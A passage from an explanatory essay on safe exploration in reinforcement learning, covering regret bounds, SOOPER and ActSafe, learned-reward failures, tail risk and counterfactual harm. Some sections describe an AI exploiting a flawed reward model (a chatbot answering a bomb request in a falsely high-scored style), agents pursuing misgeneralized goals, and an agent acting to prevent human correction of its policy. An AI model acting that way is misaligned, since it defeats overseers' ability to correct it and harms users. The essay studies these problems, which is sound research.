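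The √T/ρ term comes from comparing two environments. In one, the action with the higher reward causes harm exactly at the limit, and in the other it exceeds the limit by about 1/√T. With a million episodes, that excess is 0.001, which is too small to detect reliably. To be safe in both environments, the agent has to choose an action with a lower reward about 1% of the time. If that action's harm is ρ = 0.1 below the limit, choosing it 1% of the time offsets the excess of 0.001. The agent therefore loses about 10,000 in reward over the run, which is √T/ρ.

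The 1/(dρ) term comes from two environments in which a pair of profitable actions swap costs, so the agent doesn't know which action is safe. A policy that is safe in both environments can choose these actions in only about d/ρ of episodes. Each such choice gives information proportional to ρ², so the agent gains information at a rate of about dρ per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to learn which action is safe. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that means about 1,000 episodes, spent mostly on the baseline.

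A baseline still helps a great deal. Zuo and Stradi compare their algorithm with a 2025 algorithm that starts without a safe policy and breaks the limit while searching for one. The 2025 algorithm's total violation is of order 1/ρ⁴, which is 16 at ρ = 0.5 but 10,000 at ρ = 0.1. With a baseline, the violation is zero if the designer's figure for the baseline's cost is right. If the baseline in the mixing example had a cost of 0.55 instead of 0.4, the mixture could have a cost of 0.62.

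### How much the guarantee covers

The figure of 2,020 is useful for comparing methods but doesn't predict how much an agent would lose. The full bound also grows with the size of the environment. For 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with the same margins, the search term alone is 64 million, which is more than the 10 million an agent could lose at most in a million episodes.

A more serious reservation is that the limit applies to expected cost, which can hide rare disasters. The expected cost is also averaged over the coin toss that picks the policy. In the mixing example, one episode in five runs a policy whose expected cost may be 0.9, nearly twice the limit, and the guarantee does not rule out a single disastrous action. If a cost of 1 means a fatal crash, a limit of 0.5 allows a crash in half of all episodes, on average.

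A very low limit would keep such events rare, but it leaves almost no margin. Because costs can't be negative, no policy can be more than 0.0001 below a limit of 0.0001, so ρ is at most 0.0001. The term √T/ρ then exceeds T until T reaches 100 million. An agent that can lose at most 1 per episode can't have regret above T anyway, so the regret bound is uninformative until then. Over that many episodes, the limit allows 10,000 fatal crashes. A sharper analysis for rare costs might make the bound informative sooner. The current theory suits frequent, moderate harms such as wear or energy use much better than catastrophes.

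### Exploring for any task, and protecting reward

Huang and colleagues let the agent explore before it has a task. It observes costs but no rewards, and every episode must stay within the limit. The designer can then choose any reward function, and the agent must produce a good policy for it without further trials. Their method, SWEET, starts from the baseline. As its data improve, it identifies policies whose estimated cost plus the largest possible error is within the limit, and runs the one whose estimates are most uncertain.

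If total reward and total cost per episode are at most 1, and safety matters only while exploring, SWEET needs about

(HS²A/ρ²) × (1/ε² + 1/d²) episodes.

Without the safety requirement, the best known figure is HS²A/ε². The title's "nearly no additional" is therefore fair only if one treats the margins as constants. With ε = 0.05 and d = 0.1, safe exploration takes 5 times as many episodes when ρ = 0.5 and 31 times as many when ρ = 0.2.

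The agent can learn about policies that it could never safely run on their own by running them as part of a mixture. If a mixture contains 20% of a dangerous policy, it visits that policy's states a fifth as often. The proof uses the fact that the uncertainty about the dangerous policy is then at most five times the uncertainty about the mixture. To know the dangerous policy to a given precision, the agent has to know the mixture five times as precisely, which takes about 25 times as much data.

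A baseline can also protect reward instead of limiting a separate measure of harm. Huang and colleagues describe this "conservative" learning as a special case in which total expected reward has to stay above a threshold. Wu and colleagues studied it for bandits in 2016, requiring that the agent's running total never fall more than a chosen percentage below what the baseline would have earned. Suppose the baseline arm yields a reward of 0.5 per round and the agent must keep at least 90% of that. Each baseline round then adds 0.05 more than required, and trying an arm that may yield nothing can use up 0.45 of that surplus, so the agent can make one trial after every nine baseline rounds.

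This works much like baseline mixing, but the savings build up. After 1,000 baseline rounds, the agent has saved 50 units of reward and could pull a worthless arm 111 times in a row. A shop testing new prices may accept this, since a good month makes up for a bad one. Patients in a medical trial would not accept 1,000 careful treatments as justification for 111 reckless ones.

### SOOPER and ActSafe

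The bounds so far mostly apply to environments with few states. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method for robots with continuous positions and speeds. Its baseline is a cautious policy that the designer trained on recorded data or in a simulator. SOOPER explores optimistically and falls back on the cautious policy when it has to.

1. Before each action, the agent adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes this action and then follows the cautious policy.
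2. If the sum is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy acts instead.
3. After the episode, the agent uses the new data to update several neural networks that predict how the environment responds. Where their predictions disagree, it treats the environment as uncertain.
4. It trains its next policy in simulated episodes generated by these networks, with a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there.

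Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 12, the agent goes ahead. If the estimate is 16, it falls back on the cautious policy. Unlike the coin toss, this rule accounts for what has already happened in the current episode. Step 4 lets the agent practise dangerous manoeuvres where they harm nobody. It also teaches the agent to avoid situations that need the cautious policy whenever it can get more reward another way.

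Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER respects the limit on expected cost in every episode. They also prove that its cumulative regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which requires very regular dynamics. The proof also assumes that the cautious policy has no higher expected cost than the best safe policy from any state, which is a strong assumption for a policy from an imperfect simulator.

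Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies under slightly wrong physics, then let the agents continue training under the correct physics. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of the competitors that also stayed safe. They then tried it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre at higher speed counted more toward the limit. They report that in five training runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout. It also improved safely when the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

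This is good evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator, but the test covered only one small car on one short task. The method also assumes that something resets the agent after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an older method from a group with several of the same authors, splits learning into two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores the task and picks the policy whose results it is least able to predict, choosing only from policies it can show to be safe. What it learns lets it add more policies to the safe set. After these episodes, it starts to maximise reward.

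The split affects ActSafe's guarantee. Its theorem, proved by As and colleagues, ensures that every episode is safe and that the agent ends up with a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach, but it doesn't limit how badly the agent does the task in the meantime. ActSafe therefore has a guarantee on simple regret, while SOOPER has one on cumulative regret. The number of episodes the ActSafe theorem requires also grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. Wendl and colleagues did not run ActSafe in their experiments, so SOOPER's advantage over it rests on theory.

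In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring. A version without the pessimism did incur costs but reached a higher final reward. In harder tasks with camera images, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit far less than competing methods. Before those runs, however, the agent had a 200,000-step warm-up without safety enforcement. As and colleagues argue that this warm-up resembles supervised data collection, and they note that it made up less than 5% of the data. But a real robot would need some other protection during those steps, when it has the least data to learn from.

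### When faster learning does less harm

The researcher mentioned earlier, who worked on Safety Gym, once joked that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. The researcher expected more efficient learning to make exploration safer for now, but added that designers might eventually have to speed up learning about safety by slowing down learning about other things.

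The total harm in training is the number of episodes multiplied by the average harm in each. Learning from fewer samples reduces the total as long as that average stays about the same. An agent that crashes in 1% of episodes and needs 10,000 episodes to learn crashes 100 times. With the same crash rate and half as many episodes, it crashes 50 times. But an agent can learn faster by taking more risks. One that needs only 2,000 episodes but crashes in 10% of them crashes 200 times. Sample complexity alone therefore doesn't determine which of two methods is safer to train.

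With baseline mixing, the two goals conflict. An agent that runs the baseline 80% of the time needs about five times as many episodes to collect the same data on a new policy. This delay comes from the agent's caution, and it mostly reduces reward. In Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, the agent also spends its first episodes looking for a safer baseline and ignores the task. This is worthwhile in a long run, but with d = 0.001 and ρ = 0.5 the search takes about 2,000 episodes, so an agent with only 1,000 might never get to the task.

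In the experiments, exploring to learn what is safe sometimes conflicts with earning reward and sometimes helps. When Wendl and colleagues varied SOOPER's bonus for uncertain situations on the task of swinging up a pole, regret was lowest at a medium setting. With too small a bonus, the agent didn't learn enough to widen its range of safe behaviour, and with too large a one, it spent time on information it didn't need. As and colleagues tested ActSafe on tasks where the agent receives no reward until it is close to the goal. ActSafe's early exploration, meant to find out what was safe, also helped it find the goal, and an agent that pursued only the reward did much worse.

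Prior knowledge can reduce both the harm and the number of episodes. In another of Wendl and colleagues' tests, a robot had to reach a target half the usual size among obstacles. Agents that learned the task from scratch had not mastered it after 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on. SOOPER mastered it when it started from a policy trained on the larger target. An agent that started from the same policy but fell back on braking also stayed safe but learned more slowly.

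## Whether low regret means little harm

An agent that achieves low regret may still have done more than a little harm, for four reasons. The reward may be wrong, the average may hide rare disasters, it may also hide people who ended up worse off, and the agent may explore in pursuit of a goal its designers never intended. Each is a problem for the proposal, from the commenter quoted earlier, that safe exploration is just low-regret learning.

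### When the reward is inaccurate

Designers often can't write down the reward for a complicated task, so they train a *reward model* to predict how people would judge the agent's behaviour, and then train the agent to score highly on it. An agent can have almost no regret by the model's scores but high regret by the true reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an accurate reward model prevents this.

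Let R be the true reward, R̂ the model's prediction and D the distribution of situations and actions in the training data. The model's error is the average over D of

|R̂ − R| / (range of R).

If J(π) is the expected total true reward of policy π, its regret is

(max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J),

which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. This is a rescaled simple regret, since it ignores losses during learning. The data distribution is *safe* for an error ε and a regret limit L if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L, assuming that the agent does as well as possible by the model's scores. If it isn't safe, an *error–regret mismatch* can occur, in which a reward model is accurate on average but produces a bad policy.

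This example is a small version of one in Lukas Fluri's post about the paper. Someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. The chatbot can refuse, which has a true reward of 1, or answer in any of 1,000 styles, such as in a rare language or with a cat emoji in place of every space, each with a true reward of 0. Refusals make up 90% of the training data and each harmful style 0.01%. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except one harmful style, which it scores at 2. Its average error on the training data is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, but a chatbot that maximises the model's score will always answer in that style, which gives it a regret of 1, the worst possible.

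Fluri and colleagues proved that a small enough error guarantees low regret if the data include every action in every situation. In the example, any error below 0.0001 is small enough, because the reward model then has to score the refusal above every harmful style. In general, the largest error that guarantees low regret is proportional to the share of the data made up by the rarest combination of situation and action. A real chatbot has far more than 1,000 possible bad answers, so nobody could train a reward model that accurately.

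For any fixed error, however, a mismatch is possible whenever some bad policy's behaviour makes up a smaller share of the data than that error. Choosing the data more carefully may not help. Suppose the designer can only get the error down to 0.001. Refusals need some of the data, so however the designer divides the rest among the 1,000 harmful styles, at least one style will make up less than 0.1% of the total.

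Developers who train language models on human feedback usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Fluri and colleagues proved that a mismatch can still occur if, for every request, there is some bad answer that the original model gives rarely enough. The penalty raises the false score required to make the new model favor that answer, but only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. Suppose the original chatbot gives each answer as often as it appears in the data, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. A false score of about 2.1 is then enough to make the new chatbot use the harmful style 90% of the time, and the error is still about 0.0002.

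These worst-case results prove that a reward model with a low error can be dangerous, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that basic alignment methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. Designers can also ask people to judge the answers that the trained chatbot actually gives, which would expose the false score at once. ReQueST, described earlier, does something similar with imagined behaviour, before anyone gets hurt. But correcting one false score leaves 999 other harmful styles, and the next round of training may find another that the reward model scores too highly.

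### Rare disasters

A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 10, the same as a certain loss of 10. If two arms have these payoffs, an agent can pull the risky one for 1,000 rounds with zero regret, because regret compares expected payoffs. On average, it will lose 1,000 ten times, and its chance of never doing so is about 1 in 23,000.

Other kinds of guarantee do distinguish the two arms, though not always in the direction one would want.

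| Measure of the loss in one round | Certain loss of 10 | 1% chance of losing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 10 |
| Limit that holds with 95% probability | 10 | 0 |
| Limit that holds with 99.5% probability | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 10 | 200 |

A *high-probability* guarantee at the 95% level makes the gamble look safer than the certain loss. It doesn't cover the other 5% of cases, so it would be the same if the rare loss were a million. A *tail-risk* guarantee limits a quantity like the one in the last row, called the *conditional value-at-risk*, which grows with the size of the rare loss.

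Bad luck while learning is a separate risk, even if no arm is dangerous. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) studied algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins bound, the lowest expected regret possible in the long run. For many kinds of reward, including those that follow a bell curve, they proved that the chance of a regret above x is roughly 1/x, for large values of x up to a fraction of the number of rounds. As with the earlier limit on catastrophes, dividing the expected regret by x gives an upper limit on this chance, and these algorithms do little better than that limit as the number of rounds grows.

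The very bad runs usually begin with bad luck on the best arm. Take again the treatments that cure 60% and 50% of patients, with a million patients. To keep its expected regret as low as possible, the agent can afford to use a treatment that has never worked only about

ln(1,000,000) / kl(0, 0.5) ≈ 20 times

in the whole run. If the better treatment fails on all 20 occasions, nearly everyone gets the worse one, and about 100,000 more patients go uncured. The chance of this, as mentioned earlier, is about one in 90 million. With bell-curve rewards it is closer to one in a million, because there is no limit to how bad a single result can look, so one or two terrible results can be enough. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the analysis to a much wider range of rewards and showed that two commonly studied classes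 lack the property behind the 1/x rule.

Odds like these would matter little to a single hospital. A more practical concern is that the algorithm may rely on a wrong assumption. Fan and Glynn considered an algorithm that treats the variability of the rewards as known. If the best arm's rewards vary more than assumed, even the algorithm's expected regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

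Extra exploration makes very bad runs rarer. If the agent explores twice as much, the chance that regret exceeds x falls from about 1/x to about 1/x² or less, but about twice as many patients get the worse treatment in an ordinary run.

A defender of expected regret can reply that the designer should have assigned the disaster a larger loss. If losing 1,000 at once is worse than losing 10 a hundred times, the designer might set the loss at 5,000. The gamble then has an expected loss of 50, and every pull of the risky arm adds to regret. Researchers have also built bandit algorithms that rank arms by tail risk instead of average reward. Both approaches answer the objection in principle, but the agent still has to find out that the disaster can happen. If it happens once in 10,000 pulls, the agent has a 90% chance of not seeing it in the first 1,000. Until then, the arm will look safe by either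 method unless someone has warned the agent.

### People who end up worse off

When a new treatment cures 60 patients in 100 and the old one cures 50, the new one may cure everyone the old one would have cured and ten more, or it may fail some of the patients the old one would have cured.

| Patients in every 100 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with either treatment | 50 | 10 |
| Recover only with the new one | 10 | 50 |
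| Recover only with the old one | 0 | 40 |
| Recover with neither | 40 | 0 |

Giving everyone the new treatment has zero regret in both cases. It harms nobody in case 1, but in case 2 it doesn't cure 40 patients whom the old treatment would have cured. A trial can't distinguish the cases, because each patient gets only one treatment. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses environments that differ in a similar way to prove that any objective that ignores what would have happened otherwise is harmful in some environment.

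Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add this kind of harm to the objective. The designer picks a reference action a′, such as a milder treatment. Let Y(a) be the outcome a patient would have after action a. The action harms the patient if Y(a) is lower than Y(a′), and the *harm rate* is the probability of this among patients in state x:

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) given x).

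The agent then maximises the discounted sum of

Y(a) − β · HR(x; a, a′),

where β is the amount of benefit the designer would give up to reduce the harm rate from 1 to 0. In Li and colleagues' opening example, four patients each get surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves the patient worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29, and only a quarter of the cases involve harm.

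Almost any treatment looks harmless next to a bad enough alternative, so the choice of reference strongly affects what counts as harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead measures harm against a default level of well-being, but someone has to choose that default too.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so Li and colleagues have to assume how closely the two are correlated. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and each treatment's outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. From the same data, their formula gives a harm rate of 36% if the outcomes are uncorrelated, 31% if the correlation is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations, which shows how uncertain the harm rate is but doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

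They prove a regret bound for this combined objective, which is the average outcome minus β times the share of patients harmed. Regret here is the final policy's shortfall on this objective. The agent learns that policy from existing records, without experimenting on anyone. But low regret doesn't guarantee little harm. With β = 5, suppose the reference treatment has an average outcome of 10, and another has 11.99 but harms 40% of patients. Their scores are 10 and 11.99 − 5 × 0.4 = 9.99. An agent that picks the second treatment has a regret of only 0.01 but harms 40% of its patients.

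To limit harm as well, Li and colleagues assume that near-ties of this kind are uncommon. Under their *margin condition*, the best action beats the next best by less than t in at most a share C·t^α of states, for some constants C and α. The learned policy's harm then differs from that of the best policy by at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · (C + 1) · ((1 − γ) · regret)^(α/(α+1)),

where γ is the discount factor and both quantities are totals over time. If α = 1, reducing regret by a factor of 100 reduces this bound only by a factor of 10. If α is very large, the two shrink at nearly the same rate. In either case, the bound doesn't cover harm that the best policy does itself, and a small β can leave a lot of that.

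In simulations, the method had the lowest average harm of the four policies tested and the second-best outcomes. Li and colleagues also applied it to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. These are their estimates when the outcomes are uncorrelated.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.3 | 38% |
| Best outcome, ignoring harm | 6.1 | 27% |
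| Harm penalty, β = 3 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Harm penalty, β = 7 | 5.1 | 6.5% |

The penalty more than halves harm but also makes the outcome 12 to 16% worse, a larger difference than Li and colleagues suggest by calling the outcome "comparable". They report that the policy that ignores harm has the same harm rate at every correlation they tried, even though their formula makes harm depend on the correlation. This makes their check on the assumed correlation less informative than it looks.

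Someone who judges policies by their average outcome can answer that a patient who doesn't know which group she belongs to should want the treatment with a 60% chance of success. In case 2, avoiding all harm means giving everyone the old treatment, which leaves ten more patients in every hundred uncured. If doctors could tell the groups apart, the policy with the best average outcome would already treat them differently. The penalty therefore matters mainly among patients who look alike to the doctor. It is justified for them only if making one patient worse off is worse than failing to help another, as many doctors believe.

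### Exploring for the wrong goal

Between 2019 and 2020, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated what an agent's exploration is for. Shah came up with the distinction between exploring within an episode and across episodes, which Hubinger used in the discussion described earlier. Within an episode, the trained policy decides what to investigate. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and would check how much health a certain monster had in the current game. Across episodes, an algorithm written by people does the exploring.

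Hubinger and Shah also discussed what counts as an accidental mistake, and Hubinger considered three definitions. To an engineer, an accident is any unintended failure, which covers most of AI safety. To the agent, an accident is a failure that it didn't intend, but this makes sense only if the agent has coherent goals, and avoiding such failures is part of being capable. If an accident is anything that earns a low reward, every failure in an unfamiliar situation is one. Hubinger therefore doubted that the idea of an accidental mistake was useful. Shah replied that he had only been describing how machine-learning researchers use the term "safe exploration", and that giving it a second meaning would cause confusion. He agreed that the engineer's definition doesn't suit powerful AI systems, but thought it worked well for the systems of the time.

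Hubinger worried most about an agent that has learned a goal of its own, because exploration can make it better at pursuing that goal without correcting the goal. For example, an agent trained in small mazes where a green arrow always marked the exit may have learned to look for arrows instead of exits, and its regret in training would be zero either way. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it would explore to find the arrow. It would have no reason to visit both the arrow and the exit to find out which one its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the right-hand wall behaved much like this.

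Shah replied that the agent's learned goal doesn't affect exploration across episodes, because the designers' algorithm controls that exploration and ordinary training rewards the agent only for what happens within an episode. Shah added that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore to learn it, using the same value-of-information calculation as for anything else. Shah also thought that an agent's accidental mistakes and its attempts to deceive or hurt people while exploring were almost unrelated problems and shouldn't share a name.

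Hubinger accepted the distinction between the two kinds of exploration, but said that it blurs when an agent keeps learning while in use. He also said that nobody knew how to produce an agent with the right uncertainty about its objective, or how to check that an agent had it. Shah is right about ordinary training in episodes, where designers can collect whatever data they need to correct a goal. Shah's second reply describes what a good agent would do, but how to produce one is still largely an open question. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argue that researchers still pay too little attention to how training explores an agent's possible motivations.

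### When the agent can't find out what people want

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) calculates how much an agent can lose if it never learns the true reward. Its measure, *proportional regret*, is the share of the gap between the best and worst policies that the agent loses, the same ratio that Fluri and colleagues use. Suppose the true reward could be either R or its exact opposite, −R. The best policy for one is then the worst for the other, so a policy that loses a share p of the gap under R loses 1 − p under −R. At least one of these shares is half or more, so no policy is guaranteed to lose less than half. For example, if an agent is rewarded for being in one of two rooms and doesn't know which, it can do no better than spend half its time in each.

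The theorem applies only if a reward and its opposite are both possible, and few designers are that uncertain about what they want. With a narrower range of possible rewards, the agent may be able to guarantee a much smaller loss.

People can also correct the agent later. Turner proved that if they correct it after t steps, and it can always return to its starting point within k steps, it loses at most a share 1 − γ^(t+k) of the attainable value, where γ is the discount factor. With t = 10 and k = 5, that is 14% for γ = 0.99 and 1.5% for γ = 0.999. But if the agent's first step takes it permanently into one of the rooms and the reward was for the other, it loses all the attainable value even if people correct it afterward. Turner also assumes that people can replace the agent's policy with any other, and acknowledges that an agent may act to prevent this.

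Designers can instead test the agent's goal during training by looking for situations where a wrong goal leads to high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with the mouse that learns to run to the corner instead of looking for cheese. Ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to have the cheese elsewhere before the mouse learned the right goal. The regret-based methods needed 1% at most, because they kept returning to mazes where the mouse fell far short of the best possible reward. The most advanced method performed well in all three test environments even when only one maze in 100,000 could reveal a wrong goal, but the researchers had to give it the exact best reward for each maze. When it estimated that reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests. The approach also depends on the reward being accurate in the rare mazes that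 reveal a wrong goal, and a learned reward model is most likely to be wrong in rare situations.
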